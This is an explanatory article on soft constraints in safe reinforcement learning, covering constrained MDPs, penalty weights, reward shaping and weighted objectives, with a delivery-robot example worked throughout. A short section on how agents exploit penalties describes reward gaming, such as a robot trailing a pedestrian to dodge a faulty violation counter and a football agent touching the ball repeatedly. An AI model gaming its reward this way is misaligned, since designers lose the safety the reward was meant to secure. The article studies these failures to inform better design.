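# Soft constraints in safe reinforcement learning: reward penalties, weighted rewards and constrained policy optimisation

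## What is a soft safety constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and over many attempts comes to favour the behaviour that earns the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds safety requirements. A soft constraint builds such a requirement into what the agent optimises but leaves all actions available while it learns. The agent should eventually learn to meet the requirement, but it may break it many times first. A hard constraint holds for every action from the start, usually because a filter replaces or forbids unsafe actions.

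Without some added safety constraint, the way reinforcement learning agents learn makes accidents likely. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better, so it must also try actions whose results it does not know. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of safety methods for robots, Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) attribute the risk to this exploration, because some of the untried actions will be unsafe and the agent takes them in the hope of a higher reward later.

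### Rewards, costs and limits

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, which describes its situation, and chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise.

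The return is the total reward that the agent collects over a run, or episode. Most work discounts it: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return:

J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γ^t r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

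Safety enters as a second number. At each step the environment also reports a cost c(s, a), which counts safety violations, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost, with the same formula as J_R but with c in place of r. The designer sets a limit d on that total. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, which has any number of costs, each with its own limit. The agent gains nothing by reducing a cost that is already below its limit, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding one.

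For example, suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes at the start of each delivery. The fast route crosses a busy square and gives a reward of 10, while the slow route gives a reward of 6. The cost is the number of times the robot passes too close to a pedestrian, which averages 4 per delivery on the fast route and is always 0 on the slow route. The cost limit is 1. Each delivery is an episode with a single decision, so discounting has no effect.

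If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 4p. The limit therefore requires p ≤ 1/4. Since the reward grows with p, the best choice is p = 1/4.

| Share of deliveries by the fast route | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| One in four | 7 | 1 | Yes (the optimum) |
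| One in two | 8 | 2 | No |
| All | 10 | 4 | No |

Under the best policy, hardly any delivery has a cost close to the average. Three in four have zero cost, and the rest have a cost of 4 on average, four times the limit. The constraint limits only the average cost, so it protects poorly against rare episodes with very high costs.

### How visit frequencies turn the problem into a linear program

The robot's problem takes one line of algebra because it has one state. With many states, J_R is an awkward function of the policy, since a choice made in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the later ones. The standard remedy is a change of variables. Instead of the policy's probabilities, one works with

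x(s, a) = Σₜ γ^t Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The technical name for the whole collection of these visit frequencies is an occupancy measure. (Some authors multiply it by 1 − γ so that the frequencies add up to 1; they must then multiply the limit by the same factor.)

Each visit to a state-action pair pays r(s, a) and costs c(s, a), so the two totals become plain weighted sums:

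J_R = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and J_C = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

Both are linear in x. Not every set of numbers x is possible, however, because the agent cannot be in a state more often than it arrives there. For every state s the frequencies must satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). On the left stand the visits to s. On the right stand the starts in s and the arrivals from elsewhere, discounted by one step. Together with the condition that no x is negative, these equations pick out exactly the frequencies that some policy can produce.

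The CMDP has now become a linear program: maximise a linear function under linear equalities and inequalities. Good algorithms for such problems have existed for decades. Once the solver has found the best x, one recovers the policy by division, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

Where the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches the state, so the policy can choose any action there. For the robot, the unknowns are x_fast and x_slow, and the flow equation reduces to x_fast + x_slow = 1. The program is to maximise 10 x_fast + 6 x_slow subject to this equation and 4 x_fast ≤ 1. The solution is again x_fast = 1/4.

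Letting policies use memory, for example to track the cost incurred so far, would not improve on this recipe. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof. Dividing any policy's visit frequencies as above gives a memoryless policy. By the flow equations, this second policy has the same visit frequencies as the first, and therefore the same expected reward and cost. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the underlying theory, including the existence of an optimal memoryless policy in finite CMDPs, to Eitan Altman's 1999 work.

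The linear program needs the transition probabilities P as input and has one unknown for every state-action pair. A learning agent usually does not have P, and a robot with cameras and continuous joint angles has far too many states to list. The linear program therefore mainly defines the right answer, which learning methods try to approximate from experience.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

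An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. When episodes have a fixed length, backward induction can find one by choosing the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the beginning. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that this procedure can fail when there is a limit on cost, because the optimal policy may have to randomise and backward induction never produces a randomised policy. The robot, for example, has two deterministic policies, but "always fast" is infeasible and "always slow" leaves the whole allowance unused.

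The change follows from the geometry of the possible visit frequencies. Without a cost limit, they form a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. The limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where each point is a mixture of the policies at the edge's two ends. The robot's optimum lies a quarter of the way from "always slow" to "always fast".

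The reward lost by not randomising can be large. Suppose the limit were 3.9 instead of 1. The robot could then take the fast route on 97.5 per cent of deliveries and earn 9.9, while the best deterministic policy would still earn 6. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the loss can be as large as the gap between the best and worst policies.

Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomising in connection with several constraints, but the robot example shows that a single constraint can require it. The number of constraints does limit how much randomising is needed. For problems that measure reward and cost as long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent under K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar bound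 for discounted problems.

Engineers may still object to any randomness in a policy. The blog post takes this objection seriously, because if chance decides what a customer sees or how a car drives, someone will ask who is accountable for the outcome and how to explain it. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make the behaviour reproducible, but they don't resolve the questions of accountability and explanation. Requiring a deterministic policy creates a different problem, because even checking whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time.

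The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of one-way streets allows a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. The junctions become states and the streets become actions, with a reward of 1 for each departure from home. A deterministic policy follows a fixed path, so the number of steps it takes to get back home can be calculated from its discounted return. An upper and a lower bound on that return can force the number of steps to equal the number of junctions. A feasible deterministic policy then exists exactly when the round trip does.

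*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* also shows that with a single limit on a long-run average, a round-robin policy, which rotates among actions on a fixed schedule, is optimal. The robot would take the fast route on every fourth delivery, which requires a counter but no randomness.

A second result of ordinary theory, that one policy is best from every starting state, no longer holds under constraints. The best behaviour in one place can depend on how often the agent starts somewhere else. Suppose half of all deliveries leave from a second depot, which has only a slow and harmless route. The limit on average cost over all deliveries is still 1, so the robot can now take the fast route on half of its trips from the first depot, twice as often as before. The pedestrians in the square are no safer than they were. Because the limit applies only to the total, the agent incurs cost wherever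 doing so earns the most reward.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard constraints

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the most widely used classification, which ranks safety requirements by strength. Let a constraint function be positive when something unsafe happens. At Level III, hard constraints, the function must stay at or below zero at every step. At Level II, probabilistic constraints, it must do so with at least a stated probability p. At Level I, the system only encourages safety, usually in one of two ways. The designer can let the function exceed its limit by ε and penalise that excess in the objective, or can limit the expected total of the violations over a whole trajectory. The second form is the CMDP constraint J_C(π) ≤ d, so the CMDP belongs to the weakest level.

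The reward the robot can earn depends on the level of constraint. Under a hard constraint, it must always take the slow route, for a reward of 6. Suppose instead that every trip by the fast route involves at least one close pass, and that the designer requires nine out of ten deliveries to have none. The robot can then take the fast route one time in ten and earn 6.4. Under the soft limit on the average, it can earn 7.

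Brunke and colleagues call J_C(π) ≤ d soft because it constrains an average, which leaves individual steps unprotected, even though it is an exact inequality that a linear program satisfies exactly. Guerrier and colleagues adopt the same three names but stress what happens during training. On their account, soft methods aim for a policy that eventually satisfies the constraints, and do not alter the agent's actions to keep it out of unsafe states. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe soft methods similarly. The agent can explore all actions and states regardless of safety, tends to be least safe at the beginning, and usually converges to a safer policy, but without a formal guarantee.

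The two criteria can lead to different classifications. Brunke and colleagues mention CMDP methods that provably satisfy their constraints throughout learning, which combine a Level I requirement with strict enforcement. The second criterion matters more to someone about to switch on a robot, because it determines whether the agent can still take unsafe actions while it learns. From here on, a soft constraint means one that does not rule out unsafe actions during learning.

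A designer can also choose constraints other than a limit on the expected total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews seven common forms. Some are much harder to compute with than an expected total. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents an efficient algorithm for a broad class that includes constraints which must hold with certainty or with a given probability, but the algorithm may violate them by a small amount. The paper also shows that no efficient algorithm can give a better guarantee for the whole class unless P = NP.

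Hard constraints typically rely on an action filter, or shield, which checks each action before it takes effect. Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by how they handle unsafe actions. Action replacement substitutes a safe action, such as one from a failsafe controller; action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice; and action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. The filter allows an action only if, according to a model of the system, every state it could lead to is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three kept the agent safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms.

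### Why people accept soft constraints

The filter's strength depends on a model, and supplying that model is the main difficulty. The model may simplify the real system, but it must cover everything relevant to safety and be conservative wherever there is uncertainty. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) likewise lists reliance on prior knowledge of the system as a key drawback of shielding. Performance can suffer even when the model is valid. Brunke and colleagues observe that classical robust control usually performs poorly because it plans for the worst case. For example, a delivery robot that had to prove that no pedestrian could step into its path might never enter the square.

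A soft method needs only the cost signal, which counts violations after they occur. Krasowski and colleagues consider this its main advantage, and they report that most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety in this way. The disadvantage is that the agent has to experience danger to learn about it. The robot learns that the fast route has an average cost of 4 by driving it repeatedly past real pedestrians. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend soft methods for settings where unsafe actions do no major damage. Training in simulation avoids endangering pedestrians, but Guerrier and colleagues warn that simulators and real environments inevitably differ, so a policy that respects its limit in simulation may exceed it in the real environment.

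Soft methods differ in how they bring cost into the optimisation. The simplest subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and trains the agent on the difference. Weighted sums extend this to several rewards, using weights to set the trade-offs between them. Primal-dual methods adjust the penalty weight during training, raising it when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Mixture methods train a collection of policies and draw one at random for each episode, so that the averages meet the limits even if no single policy does. Constrained policy optimisation restricts how far each update can move the policy, which bounds how far the new policy can exceed the limit.

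## When does a penalty in the reward enforce a limit?

The simplest soft method changes only the reward, not the learning algorithm. The designer fixes a penalty weight λ before training, and at every step the agent receives r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) instead of r(s, a). Over an episode, the agent therefore maximises J_R(π) − λ J_C(π), which does not include the limit d.

For the delivery robot, the penalised reward averages 10 − 4λ for a trip by the fast route and 6 for a trip by the slow route. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average penalised reward is 6 + 4p(1 − λ). When λ is below 1, this grows with p, so the robot always takes the fast route and incurs a cost of 4 against a limit of 1. When λ is above 1, it always takes the slow route and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. When λ is exactly 1, every p gives 6, so the penalised reward does not favour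 the best choice, p = 1/4, over p = 1, which exceeds the limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 would move the best p to 3/4, but the robot would still switch routes at λ = 1.

The same problem arises in larger tasks. A single combined reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the solution requires randomising, no fixed λ can make it the only optimal policy.

A fixed penalty still gives a weaker guarantee. If π maximises J_R − λJ_C and has an expected cost of k, then π earns the most reward possible under a limit of k, because any policy that earned more within that limit would also have scored higher on J_R − λJ_C. However, the designer chooses λ and finds out k only after training.

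The tie at λ = 1 is a relatively mild failure, since in some problems no fixed penalty makes the constrained solution even tie for best. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in *Position*. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. With a fixed penalty c, the objective becomes cos x + c sin x. Its minimum is at π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 when c is above 1, which is needlessly cautious. At c = 1 the two ends tie, and every point between them, including the constrained solution, is worse. The robot avoids this problem because mixing its two routes gives averages on the straight line between those of the two routes. This is not guaranteed for a neural network that cannot represent every mixture of policies.

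### Why reward shaping cannot impose a limit

Designers also add terms to the reward to speed up learning, such as a bonus for progress towards a goal that the agent would rarely reach by chance. This practice is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states where each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the agent earns more by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal.

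Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and adds to the reward for each move

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give the agent 3 for a move forward and take 3 for a move back. A round trip then costs 2, just as it did without shaping. The general proof adds up the bonuses along any path:

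Σₜ γ^t [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) vanishes as T grows. For tasks that end, the usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy, so shaping shifts all returns equally and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It affects only how fast the agent learns. Bahrpeyma explains that for simple agents that keep a table of value estimates, shaping usually has the same effect as starting those estimates at Φ.

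For the same reason, shaping cannot impose a safety limit. Suppose the designer gives the busy square a potential of −4 and every other place a potential of 0. Ignoring discounting, the robot loses 4 on entering the square and gains 4 on leaving, so the fast route is still worth 10. A penalty with λ = 2 subtracts 8 on average, and the robot regains none of it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of added term preserves the optimal policy in every environment. A safety penalty has to be able to change the optimal policy, so it must not be a shaping term.

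Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, list as an advantage of penalties that they may preserve the original optimal policy. A footnote adds that this does not hold for navigation, where safe policies avoid obstacles. But this exception covers almost every case in which a penalty matters, because if the original optimal policy were already safe, the designer would not need to impose a limit.

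Potentials can still make a penalty easier to learn from. Costs are often zero until a violation occurs, so the agent gets no warning. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds to the cost a potential that rises as the expected time to the next violation shrinks. This increases the cost when the agent approaches a violation and reduces it when the agent backs away. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks, this improved the return at a given cost only when the penalty weight was small.

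### How large must a penalty be?

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to avoid a hazard entirely, as the robot does when λ is above 1. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a sufficient penalty for undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. In the simplest version of its example, each move earns a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one step from the start, and the goal is two steps away. With only this reward, the agent does best by entering the unsafe state, since this ends the episode sooner. It prefers the goal only when the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2, the total for the safe path.

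Their general formula sets the reward for entering an unsafe state just below

R̄ = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to reach an end. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies is compared in the state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences. The idea is that an agent can gain at most about (R_max − R_min) · D by behaving dangerously. If dangerous behaviour raises the chance of an unsafe ending by at least C, a penalty of that gain divided by C outweighs the gain. In the example, D = 2 and C = 1, so R̄ = −2.

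Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that if the reward for reaching an unsafe state is below R̄, the optimal policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible, whatever the other rewards. They also state that any milder penalty fails, but this is too strong. If the goal were one step away and the unsafe state were two steps away, the formula would still give −2, but the agent would choose the goal without any special penalty. The formula therefore gives a penalty that is always large enough but may be larger than a particular task needs.

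In practice D and C are unknown, so the agent instead uses the difference between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in a Safety Gym task they had modified to end the episode at any collision. Over ten runs, their agent collided far less often than agents trained with a primal-dual method or constrained policy optimisation under a cost limit of zero, but it earned less reward. The theory does not cover hazards like the robot's close passes, which do not end the delivery. It also applies only when the aim is to minimise danger, whereas the robot's limit allows an average of one close pass.

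Choosing a huge penalty because the right size is unknown makes learning harder, although the optimal policy stays as safe as it can be beyond R̄. In a small grid with a lava square, Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to −5 and found that small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed convergence. Quint and colleagues explain that a penalty much larger than the reward can make the agent adopt an overly cautious policy early on, which slows exploration. Because the agent acts almost at random at first, it may collect many penalties before it finds any reward, and learn to do nothing.

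A fivefold increase can take a penalty coefficient from too small to too large, as Achiam, Held and colleagues found in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. The cost included a predicted risk of leaving the zone soon, so coming close to the edge also added cost. They trained agents with fixed coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. With a coefficient of 1, the agents maximised reward and incurred massive costs. With 5, they minimised cost and never learned to earn any reward.

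Achiam and colleagues did not test coefficients between 1 and 5, so a value in that range may work. Their test also doesn't show why a coefficient of 5 failed. Earning nothing may have been the best policy at that coefficient, as the slow route was for the delivery robot, or the penalty may have discouraged the agents from exploring before they had learned to run.

### Penalising only the excess

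A fixed penalty charges for all cost, including the part that the limit allows. Classical penalty methods in optimisation charge only for the excess. With a weight of k on the excess, the robot maximises

6 + 4p − k · max(4p − 1, 0)

Up to p = 1/4 the penalty is zero, so the robot gains by taking the fast route more often. Beyond that, each additional unit of cost adds 1 to the reward and k to the penalty. For any k above 1, p = 1/4 is therefore the single best choice, and the designer no longer has to find an exact value of k. Squaring the excess makes the penalty gentler near the limit, but the robot then always exceeds the limit. Its cost is 1 + 1/(2k) when k is at least 1/6. The table shows the robot's expected cost in each case, with a limit of 1.

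| Penalty weight | Penalty on all cost | Penalty on the excess | Penalty on the squared excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | Anything from 0 to 4 | Anything from 1 to 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, combine the plain and squared penalties. After normalising the excess, they use the plain excess up to 1/2, its square above 1, and an equal blend in between. The plain excess pushes harder near the limit, and the square pushes harder for large violations. They prove that the plain form can enforce the limit with a finite weight, provided it is larger than the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. This multiplier is the reward the agent would gain per unit of extra allowance, which is 1 for the robot.

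The excess depends on the policy's average cost, which can't be measured from a single episode. Suppose the designer instead penalises each delivery for its own cost above 1, and that every fast trip costs exactly 4. A fast trip is then worth 10 − 3k, so the robot again makes every trip fast when k is below 4/3 and none when k is above it. The algorithm must therefore estimate the average cost and include the penalty in its objective, so changing the reward alone is no longer enough.

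Gao and colleagues train separate networks to estimate cost and strengthen the penalty as training proceeds. They also smooth the penalty's corner at the limit, which makes optimisation easier but leaves some penalty within the allowed range. They tested the method on eight simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three runs per task. On the navigation tasks, it met the limit sooner than the other methods tested. A primal-dual method earned more reward on two of the running tasks, though its cost fluctuated widely.

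Marchesini and colleagues vary the penalty in another way, by how dangerous the agent's current policy is near a hazard. They sample states around an unsafe one, run them through the policy network, and set the penalty to the share of those states where the network picks the dangerous action. The agent learns about the surrounding area without visiting all of it. In their navigation tests, this led to fewer unsafe states than a penalty for collisions alone. The designer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous in which states, although the method also generates simple rules of this kind from collisions during training.

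### Rewards from formal rules

Many safety rules concern a sequence of events, such as "once on the crossing, do not stop until you reach the pavement". Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to turn a formula into a reward. The first uses a robustness score, the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks the rule. For "always stay at least one metre from pedestrians", the score would be the smallest distance to a pedestrian during the run, minus one metre. The second translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as events occur and issues rewards accordingly.

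Quint and colleagues write rules as regular expressions, which describe patterns in a sequence of symbols, and use automata to turn the rules into costs. One rule forbids dithering, which they define as moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. The automaton advances through its states as the agent performs the pattern and outputs a cost when the pattern is complete. Because the cost of a move depends on earlier moves, they add the automaton's state to the agent's observations. In Safety Gym, adding the state gave better combinations of reward and cost at all the penalty weights they tried. Larger weights still lowered both cost and reward. A formal rule defines precisely what counts as a violation, but the designer has to choose the penalty weight λ.

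### How agents exploit penalties

If the cost function is wrong, no choice of λ will correct it. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a hand-written reward can leave out details, and the agent may then learn unsafe behaviour that earns a high reward. Suppose the robot's counter records one close pass each time the robot comes within a metre of someone. A robot that follows a single pedestrian at half a metre across the whole square would incur only one penalty.

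Bonuses have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) motivates potentials with the example of a football agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. Repeated bonuses can also favour longer episodes, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes in its study of rewards written by language models. Repeated penalties favour shorter ones. In the example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the penalty of 1 per move is meant to hurry the agent towards the goal, but it makes the unsafe state attractive because entering it is the quickest way to end the episode.

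Replacing the penalty with a constraint would not solve this problem. The robot that follows one pedestrian would also satisfy J_C ≤ 1, because the constraint uses the same faulty counter. Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend penalties on related grounds, arguing that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward and that constrained methods require both.

### Should constraints replace fixed penalties?

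Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are usually the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because a suitable coefficient is hard to find. In one of their tests, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable coefficient took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave 54 per cent or less and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more, so none landed on 70 per cent. A primal-dual method, tried with the same 20 values as step sizes, did so with 15 of them. Its accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest.

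They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good coefficient. Neither test involved reinforcement learning, so the results do not show how the methods compare when the agent must explore. But exploration would make the search riskier for a robot on real streets, because each new trial of λ would send the robot past pedestrians again.

Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability holds even when tuning is easy. Outsiders can check a stated limit, and anyone who raises it visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on the excess over a limit from this criticism.

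A penalty suits a preference with no natural threshold, such as a smooth ride, and it fits into standard training software. It often works well enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge. A model that meets its limit on the training data may also break it on new data, though penalties carry this risk too.

Marchesini and colleagues add that constrained methods need an explicitly parametrised policy, so they cannot be used with value-based algorithms, which estimate how good each action is and choose the best. A penalised reward works with any algorithm that learns from a reward. This flexibility is of limited use for the robot, because it needs a randomised policy and always choosing the best action gives a deterministic one.

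## What can a weighted sum of rewards not express?

A delivery company may care about energy use and damaged parcels as well as speed and close passes. The designer can give each concern its own reward function, r₁ to r_k, with costs entering as negative rewards, and combine them using weights:

r(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(s, a)

Expectation is linear, so the expected return of the combined reward is the same weighted sum of the separate expected returns, Σᵢ wᵢ Jᵢ(π). The penalised reward r − λc is the case with two rewards, r and −c, and weights of 1 and λ. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

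Policies can sometimes be compared without weights. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes of policies that no other policy dominates, so no reward can rise there without another falling. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights always has an outcome on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. However, the front can contain outcomes that are not the best for any choice of weights.

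### Why weights reach only the outer edge

Suppose we plot each policy as a point, with its expected cost J_C on the horizontal axis and its expected reward J_R on the vertical axis. Policies with the same value of J_R − λJ_C lie on a line of slope λ, and higher lines have higher values. The best policies for a given λ are therefore the points on the highest line of that slope that still touches the set. These points always lie on the set's convex outer edge, the path that a rubber band stretched around all the points would follow. If the front of best trade-offs between reward and cost has a dent, a policy in the dent lies inside this edge, so for every λ some other policy has a higher value.

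For example, suppose the delivery robot can also take a middle route, with a reward of 7 and a cost of 2. Neither of the other routes dominates it, since the fast route has a higher cost and the slow route has a lower reward. Under a cost limit of 2, it is the best single route. Its penalised reward, 7 − 2λ, is at least as high as the fast route's 10 − 4λ only if λ is at least 1.5, and at least as high as the slow route's 6 only if λ is at most 0.5. No λ meets both conditions, so no weight makes the middle route optimal.

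| Penalty weight λ | Fast route | Middle route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A robot that may randomise can do better than the middle route. Taking the fast route half the time and the slow route otherwise has the same average cost, 2, but a higher average reward, 8. Mixing policies fills every dent in the front. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use the fact that the set of possible visit frequencies is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose expected totals are the average of theirs. Once all randomised policies are available, every point on the front is therefore optimal for some weights, though it may tie with others. Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the weights traces the same front as varying the limits.

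The dent matters when the company can't or won't mix policies. It may insist on a deterministic policy, or its policy network may be unable to represent the mixture. It may also care about each delivery separately, and half of the mixture's deliveries have an average cost of 4.

### The monitoring problem

Ties remain even after randomising removes the dents. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how severe they can be, using a monitoring problem in which an agent patrols three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂ at the next step. From either of those, it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀.

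The two requirements take up two thirds of the time, which leaves at most a third for R₀. The agent spends exactly a third of its time in R₀ if it chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. Half of its visits to R₀ then lead to R₁, and half of its visits to R₁ lead back to R₀. In the long run it must make these two moves equally often, so it spends equal time in both places. The same holds for R₀ and R₂.

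Suppose the designer replaces the requirements with weights. The agent earns 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. The table shows which behaviour earns the highest long-run average reward. Swapping R₁ and R₂ gives the remaining cases.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Share of time in R₀ | Share in R₁ | Share in R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
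| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Return to R₀ every second step | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | The rest |
| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | Anything that avoids R₂ | 0 to 1/2 | The rest | 0 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Stay in R₁ or stay in R₂ | 0 | 0 to 1 | The rest |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Every policy | 0 to 1/2 | Any | Any |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not discuss the ties in the third and fifth rows, but those weights also fail. With the third row's weights the agent never visits R₂, and with the fifth row's it spends no time in R₀. The right policy maximises the weighted reward only when both weights equal 1. The agent then earns 1 at every step whatever it does, so staying in R₁ for ever scores just as well, and a designer who finds these weights still cannot identify the right policy from them.

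*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains such ties with the game of rock, paper, scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, Alice wins and loses equally often on average, whatever she plays. She should still pick each move with equal probability, because Bob could change his play to exploit any other strategy.

In the monitoring problem, the weights take Bob's part. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the shares of time in the three places, and subtract the requirements to get the score

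f₀ + λ₁(f₁ − 1/3) + λ₂(f₂ − 1/3)

When both weights are 1, every policy scores 1/3. If λ₂ rises to 2, staying in R₁ scores 0, while the fair-coin policy still scores 1/3. Only a policy that meets both requirements never loses score when either weight rises. Fixed weights leave this untested, which is why the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keeps adjusting the weights while the agent acts.

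### Is one reward enough for any goal?

These examples bear on a long-running dispute over the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) quotes the hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, called a scalar reward to distinguish it from a vector of several rewards. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* reports Sutton's response to a talk in 2015: "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

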